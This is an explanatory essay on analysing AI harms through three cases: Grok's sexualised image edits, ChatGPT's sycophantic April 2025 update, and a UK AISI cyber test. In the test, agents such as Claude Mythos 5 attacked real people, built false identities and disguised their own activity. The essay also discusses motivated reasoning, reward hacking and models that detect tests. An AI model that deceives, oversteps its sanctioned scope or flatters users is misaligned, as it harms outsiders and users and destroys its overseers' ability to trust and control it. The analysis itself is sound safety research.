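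Mylius cites a stronger result from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyse the reliability of a service. They said that if they had done the analysis at the start, the defects they found would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. This is still a judgement in hindsight, and it concerns service failures rather than abuse. In his own trial on an AI agent, Mylius found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, but he didn't have another team analyse the same system without STPA.

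*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied STPA to advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed what the deployed model can do. That constraint would have required X to have its limits on undressing people in place before it offered the editing feature.

### What the analysis leaves out

STPA gives no probabilities, so it can show that public replies and slow moderation are both dangerous, but not which one X should fix first. In the expected-harm formula, it shows where somebody could change N, the number of uses, or H, the harm each output does, but not how large either is. FMEA produces a number, but it is calculated from scores that someone has to guess.

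The result also depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary. An analysis of X alone would miss the Grok app, which X's January restrictions also didn't cover. Leveson and Thomas's rule is to include whatever the designers can partly control, and that would include the app, since xAI makes it. Ofcom can't follow that rule, because the law sets its boundary.

STPA is also hard to apply inside the model. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to break an image generator's architecture into parts that control one another, and left that for later work. An analyst can use STPA to show that the model's failure to refuse is dangerous, but finding out why it doesn't refuse requires testing the model and knowing how it was trained.

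The work also takes time. Rismani's team spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and those were only illustrations. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they had no good way to check predictions about failures that hadn't happened yet. A full analysis of a product that changes every few weeks would need regular updating, which would be hard for a safety team of two or three.

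### Changing the model instead

A developer could instead try to make the model unable or unwilling to produce these pictures, for example by removing sexual material from the training data. Rismani and colleagues point out that the filters used for this can be too loose, which lets adult images through, or too strict, which may leave the training set too small to produce good pictures.

Even a filter that removed all nudity from the training data would not have prevented most of the images that made the news in January. To put a woman in a bikini, a model must know what bikinis look like, and it can learn that from holiday photographs and clothing catalogues. The filter would make explicit images harder to produce, but to prevent the milder ones, a developer would also have to remove a large share of ordinary photographs.

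The other way is to train the model to refuse. Refusals work badly against phishing emails because honest requests far outnumber fraudulent ones, but the mix of requests to Grok's account in January was very different. Suppose that 650 of every 1,000 requests were for sexualised pictures, in line with CCDH's estimate, and that the person shown had agreed in 65 of those cases, an invented figure. A rule against all sexualised edits of real people would stop 585 abusive requests and refuse 65 legitimate ones. If it also wrongly refused 2% of the other 350 requests, it would turn away seven more legitimate ones. It would then stop about eight abusive requests for each legitimate one it refused.

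The same rule would work badly for a swimwear company that used the model to edit its products onto photos of its own fashion models, since nearly every request it blocked would be legitimate. How much harm a refusal does therefore depends on what users ask for, even when the refusal is trained into the weights. A product filter can be strict on X and looser for the swimwear company, while a refusal trained into shared weights affects both.

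Grok sometimes failed even when the request included information about consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that it still generated sexualised images of people when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. Neither the model nor any filter acted on that information. Training could plausibly have fixed this with almost no increase in false refusals, since few people with an honest purpose would write such a request.

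### Similar technology under different rules

The closest comparison is between Grok on X and Grok's app and website. After 14 January, the account on X largely ignored requests for bikini pictures, while the app and website still let people make sexual content. The models may not have been identical, since CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* says X had embedded "a version" of Grok. The change of 8 January is a clearer example, because charging for a feature doesn't alter any weights, yet the number of pictures fell significantly. Fading interest or bad publicity may explain some of the fall.

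Comparisons with competitors are much weaker evidence. Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) says other major AI providers applied stricter filters. But measuring how much those filters mattered would require sending the same requests to several products and establishing whether the underlying models could have fulfilled them.

Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, though a still image takes less effort to make than a video. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York Times that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. A tester who examined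 only the model would have missed all three differences.

Product remedies work only if the operator wants them or a regulator can impose them. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave technology companies weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading on their platforms. The new EU ban requires technical safeguards such as abuse detection and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Sites that exist to undress people have no reason to ask the owner of a photograph for permission. If they run on weights that anyone can download, the developer who released those weights may have been the last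 one able to add a safeguard, and the sites' operators can still try to remove it with further training.

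## ChatGPT's flattering update and the claims made for the product

In April 2025 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT, then restored the old one within five days because the new version flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI had changed the model's weights while the product looked the same to its users, whereas much of the trouble with Grok's image editing came from where X had put the feature. The ChatGPT episode is therefore a fair test of how much an analyst could learn from the model alone.

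### Five days in April

OpenAI explained the update twice within a week, more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff often test many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately, then combine them into an update and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

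OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected a fairly subtle change and didn't announce it. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

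On Sunday, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt without changing the model's weights, and it says this was meant to remove much of the harm. Someone who compared the weights from before and after the update could have found the fault and the eventual fix, which was to restore the earlier weights, but might not have thought of editing the prompt, which was quicker.

### How a popular answer overtakes a better one

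In post-training, several reward signals score each reply on things such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI thinks the April changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A woman asks ChatGPT about her plan to put her savings into a café, and her budget leaves out the rent. Reply A points this out. Reply B calls the plan brilliant and urges her to sign the lease this week. The main signal scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. The thumbs signal scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, because more people would press thumbs-up for B.

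If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total reward, A's lead over B is:

**(1 − w) × 0.3 − w × 0.5**

The lead disappears when w reaches 0.375. Below that share, training favours the honest reply, and above it the flattering one.

Now suppose that developers also try a signal that rewards replies for drawing on what the user has said before. It scores B 0.2 higher because B mentions that the user has always dreamed of owning a café.

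| Signals in the reward | A's lead over B | Chance of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.30 | Over 99% |
| 70% main, 30% thumbs | 0.06 | 95% |
| 80% main, 20% personal | 0.20 | Over 99% |
| 50% main, 30% thumbs, 20% personal | −0.04 | 12% |

Each new signal passes when developers test it alone, but using both together reverses the result. OpenAI's early assessment of the real update was similarly that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model too flattering. OpenAI gave no figures for its signals.

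The last column of the table shows why a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. A common form of this training limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/c), where d is A's lead in reward and c is a constant that sets this limit. If the odds start even and c is 0.02, a lead of 0.06 makes them about 20 to 1 in favour of A, while a deficit of 0.04 makes them about 7 to 1 against.

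People press the thumbs-up button seconds after reading a reply, but the café owner doesn't find out about the rent until the end of the month. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This change should help in cases like the café owner's, but some people stay satisfied with advice that has harmed them, or never learn that it was bad.

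Researchers had known about the problem for some time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) examined human ratings of the kind that developers use in training and found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's own views. Both people and the automatic judges trained on their ratings sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The thumbs signal therefore strengthened a tendency that ordinary ratings already encourage. Discarding the signal would still be a mistake, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

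### Whose evidence counted

Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
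| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly "off" |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed | None |

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Although the user trial involved real people, it could show only that the training had worked, not whether its aim was good. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, and the trial counted thumbs-up, so a flattering model was bound to do well. The safety tests mainly covered deliberate misuse, but flattery harms people who use the model as intended.

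The managers who approved the launch had a vaguer warning than NASA's did before Challenger. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, and some worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.

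A commercial cause is harder to establish. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions revenue, and the company withdrew the update quickly, which counts against the idea that it wanted flattery whatever the consequences. But commercial pressure can produce flattery even if nobody at a company wants it. If staff see figures for approval and use every day, but rarely figures for users' welfare, they will tend to pick versions that people enjoy and come back to.

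In June 2026 New York's attorney general, acting on behalf of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records that might settle the matter. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena's subjects include advertising, sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. The company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

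Each cause has a different possible fix. Giving less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have prevented the flattering model. Letting expert testers stop a launch would have kept it inside the company. If OpenAI had judged success by how people were doing weeks later, it would have had less reason to trust the trial. But that measure is expensive, and the next update would often be ready before the results were.

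### What flattery does to the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same kinds of requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

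They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or a more critical one. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiment with imagined conflicts.

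Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that ran this experiment as a product trial would have released the flattering version.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in political conversations, based on three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the flattering chatbot more and thought it was unbiased. The researchers traced the change in views mainly to the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts, and the enjoyment to its validation. If a developer removed the validation but left the one-sided facts, the chatbot would therefore be less pleasant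 but not much less misleading.

Both teams measured what people said soon after brief conversations. Someone who feels less willing to apologise at the end of an experiment may still apologise the next day, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a year may change far more than these participants did. The 11 models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the 50% figure doesn't describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

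### A small share of 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of distress, but did not give the total number of users. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) put that total at more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
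|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway. But they do show that a flattering model's users include people in distress. A tester who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would expect to find one or two with signs of suicidal planning, and might easily find none.

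OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.10% of users really show these signs, and that the detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, but nearly half of those would be false alarms, and it would miss another 160,000 people who needed help.

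OpenAI's automatic grader found that the new GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to all 1.2 million people. But if the model failed only one in 1,000 of them, that would still be 1,200 people a week.

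Clinicians who graded replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts differ somewhat on what makes a good reply.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update. If the share with signs of suicidal planning was the same then, that was about 750,000 people a week. OpenAI had given little priority to such conversations. It said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. OpenAI had not updated its launch tests to match this change in the distribution of prompts.

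The length of a conversation also affects the risk. *Helping people when they need it most* describes OpenAI's work to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. In it, OpenAI admitted that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn. Over 500 turns, a user has a 39% chance of receiving at least one. The chance is higher if the safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on, and a test made up of single questions won't detect that weakening. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

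### How claims about a product change its risk

A company's claims about a product influence how many people use it, what they use it for and how carefully they check its output. Advertising can therefore change every term in the expected-harm formula except the model's own probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 200 replies to medical questions. One company sells it as a writing aid. Of a million uses, 1% are medical questions, and in 10% of those cases the person acts on the reply without checking it, so five people act on dangerous advice. Another company sells the same model as a trustworthy adviser for the whole family. Of a million uses, 10% are now medical questions, and half the people act without checking, so 250 people act on dangerous advice. The second product is 50 times as dangerous because of how the company describes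 it, even though both products use the same weights.

Claims about safety can have this effect even when they are sincere. A parent who believes a chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old has less reason to look at the conversations. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, said the family had felt their son was "totally safe". According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), he also said his son wouldn't have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

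Grief and hindsight may distort such a memory, and the memory doesn't show where the family's confidence came from. People also trust chatbots because the replies are fluent and friendly. To separate the effect of these replies from the effect of claims made for the product, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, tell one that experts have made it safe and the other that it makes serious mistakes, and compare how often each group checks the answers. An accurate warning is also a claim about a product, and it should lower the risk if people read it.

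### What families and states allege

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

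Seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court began coordinating twelve of the cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to Focal News.

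OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families say it is a product and that its designers put emotional closeness ahead of safety. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. What customers expect depends partly on what the maker has told them, so under this test the same behaviour could count as a defect in a product that its maker calls safe but not in one that carries a blunt warning.

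In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's policy on parental controls, according to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Florida Phoenix, 2026).

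On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states cite the age ratings that the company claimed for its app and a promise of computing power for safety research that they say it broke. They present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

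Arizona's complaint treats the claims and the design as separate wrongs. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists counts alleging false statements about safety and suitability for teenagers, concealment of sycophancy and other features that foster dependence, and release of an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks. A court could accept any one of these and reject the others. It might find, for instance, that OpenAI tested ChatGPT reasonably well but made stronger claims to parents than the tests supported.

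OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), also mentions parental controls and reminders to take breaks. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the states' complaints may date from before then. Fortune also reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

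Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says that, besides money, the states are asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works and stronger protection for users.

### Could a test of the model have caught it?

Someone who holds the mathematical view can say that attention to managers and marketing makes a simple fault look complicated. OpenAI changed the reward, the model became sycophantic, nobody tested for it, and restoring the old weights ended the episode.

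This is largely right as an account of the April update. The test would have taken little effort. A tester could write 1,000 bad plans like the one for the café, give them to the old and new versions, and count how often each version praised them. If the old version praised 20% and the new one 35%, the difference would be more than seven times the typical sampling error. The tester wouldn't need to know anything about ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says its offline tests weren't broad or deep enough.

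But somebody has to think of testing for flattery before a launch, and then stop the launch if the result is bad. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk, and some testers had noticed a change. A rise from 20% to 35% might also seem tolerable in a tool for writing birthday speeches. To see why that rise should delay a release of ChatGPT, managers had to know how many people were asking ChatGPT whether to leave a husband or stop taking a medicine.

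Comparing a model with its previous version also shows only whether it has got worse. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so any part GPT-4o played in his death involved an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's remedy for the update, at the end of that month, was to restore an earlier version.

Testers could instead use an absolute measure, such as how often a model encourages a person in danger. OpenAI would have learned more about GPT-4o from that than from the comparison. A court still could not have determined from it whether OpenAI misled parents, because a company that finds a failure rate of one in 1,000 can publish the figure, keep quiet about it or advertise the product as safe, and the model's weights are the same in all three cases.

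## A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. Unlike the people ChatGPT flattered, they had not chosen to use the AI. AISI published one analysis in August, mostly about how it had set up the test, and another in October about the model behind most of the trouble. Anthropic, which makes that model, published its own account of similar incidents. Together, these accounts let us separate, at least roughly, the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

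### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The test took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a testing system and stopped every run within an hour.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world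 harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models had been equally prone to this, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs that did so would be about 1.7%. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference between the models because it treats the runs as independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single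 line of activity.

### What the test left open

In August AISI attributed much of what happened to its own choices. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs in real time. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

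AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. An agent that can't reach its goal legitimately may look for another way, but in some runs this agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

An engineer doing a hazard analysis could have written most of AISI's list without testing any model. Open internet access, for example, is an unsafe command if nothing limits whom the agent can contact. The engineer would have found it harder to show that the problem was urgent, because AISI had run tests this way with earlier models and judged the risk acceptable. AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. A hazard analysis can therefore go out of date when somebody replaces the model, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

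AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested, but one of the test's two unusual conditions also applies to the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that they too get the model without Fable 5's classifiers.

### Telling the model that the target was real

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once. The program running the agent therefore has the model summarise its work periodically and replaces the earlier text with the summary. In its summary, Mythos 5 called the real maintainers "personas" and described parts of the real world as simulated. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model mistook the maintainers for characters in the exercise.

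Innocent explanations for a bad action are worth testing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay from July 2026, argues that a bad action alone is not enough to infer bad intent. In one of its examples, a Claude model invented web search results, apparently to hide criticism of Anthropic. A closer look showed that the model had interpreted the criticism, which testers had planted, as an attempt to manipulate it. Its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

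Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation of AISI's incident. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that a maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while a second AI system simulated the replies from computers and websites so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model direct questions from the same starting point.

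With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. It usually stopped only when they added a section ordering it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

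If Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for a fictional character, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did, but the correction changed only what it said. The order had a large effect, even though one of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainers were out of scope. This fits advice Anthropic had given evaluators in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

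Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but not the only one. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

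### Bad arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how the models argued that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 arguments that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared.

In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, but the year really was 2026. In 17% it assumed that the exercise had authorised the attack, and argued that the maintainer couldn't be a real outsider because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on one.

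If the errors had been random, some would have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument for it. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer its attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the model had seen during 25 of these attacks and found that in 18 of them the new evidence pointed towards the maintainer being real.

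Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that depends on which conclusion would let the model finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded it, because a model that reasons its way past obstacles completes more tasks. Their evidence that training caused it is indirect, since they don't know the details of the training. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it arrives at its actions.

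### Eight models in the same hundred scenarios

To find out how common the conduct was, AISI wrote 100 simulated cyber exercises and tested eight models on them. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

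| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
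| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models were tested on the same scenarios, and a gap between 60% and 0% over hundreds of runs is too large to be due to chance. This is much better evidence of a difference between the models than the original ten runs provided. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

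Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but an analyst shouldn't trust them equally, because a low score can reflect a lack of capability even in a test meant to measure propensity. Opus 5.5 usually cited the limits of the task, or the harm, as its reason for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that a more capable model might overcome, and its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had rates of 7% and 32%.

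### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had found similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. It explained that Claude had treated real systems "as part of the exercise". *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that explanation and calls for better thinking about what models believe when their reasoning is motivated.

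Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its view by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

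Three of the models encountered much the same error but went wrong in different ways. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped once it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

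Anthropic then edited the transcripts, much as AISI had edited its summary. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the clues that the setting was real were unambiguous. A clear statement of permitted targets might have been enough for Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 needed something stronger, such as a closed network. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended.

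Tests of the model had given some warning. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not reveal how severe this could be. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Someone who knew how often evaluators misconfigure their exercises might have thought to try one. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

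### Where the recklessness came from

A model's tendencies also depend partly on the practices of the company that trained it. Anthropic trains its models partly on tasks with automatic rewards, and some have faults that let a model earn the reward by cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than its systems could check them. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as cheating or broken configuration. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

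To see what faulty training tasks could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that faulty training tasks can cause such behavior, but not that they caused it in Mythos 5. Anthropic also searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definite root cause. The rate of such reasoning had not risen during the training runs it examined.

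If faulty tasks did contribute, the model's weights and the company's working practices are compatible explanations of the same fault. An overloaded review process would be an earlier cause, and the remedy could include both retraining the model and hiring more reviewers.

### Better behaviour, or better at spotting tests

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, which came out after Mythos 5, behaved much better in AISI's scenarios. In a simulation that Anthropic based on its own incidents, the two newer models were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

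Anthropic thinks improved training explains the change. It found that biased reasoning generally declined from one released model to the next. In an experiment, more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. AISI accepts that the newer Claude models did better but says it can't confidently attribute this to their alignment, because they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

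A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. The distortion runs the other way when a model suspects that someone is assessing its conduct, because it may then hold back. AISI still counts an attack as evidence when the model calls its target simulated, because Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated.

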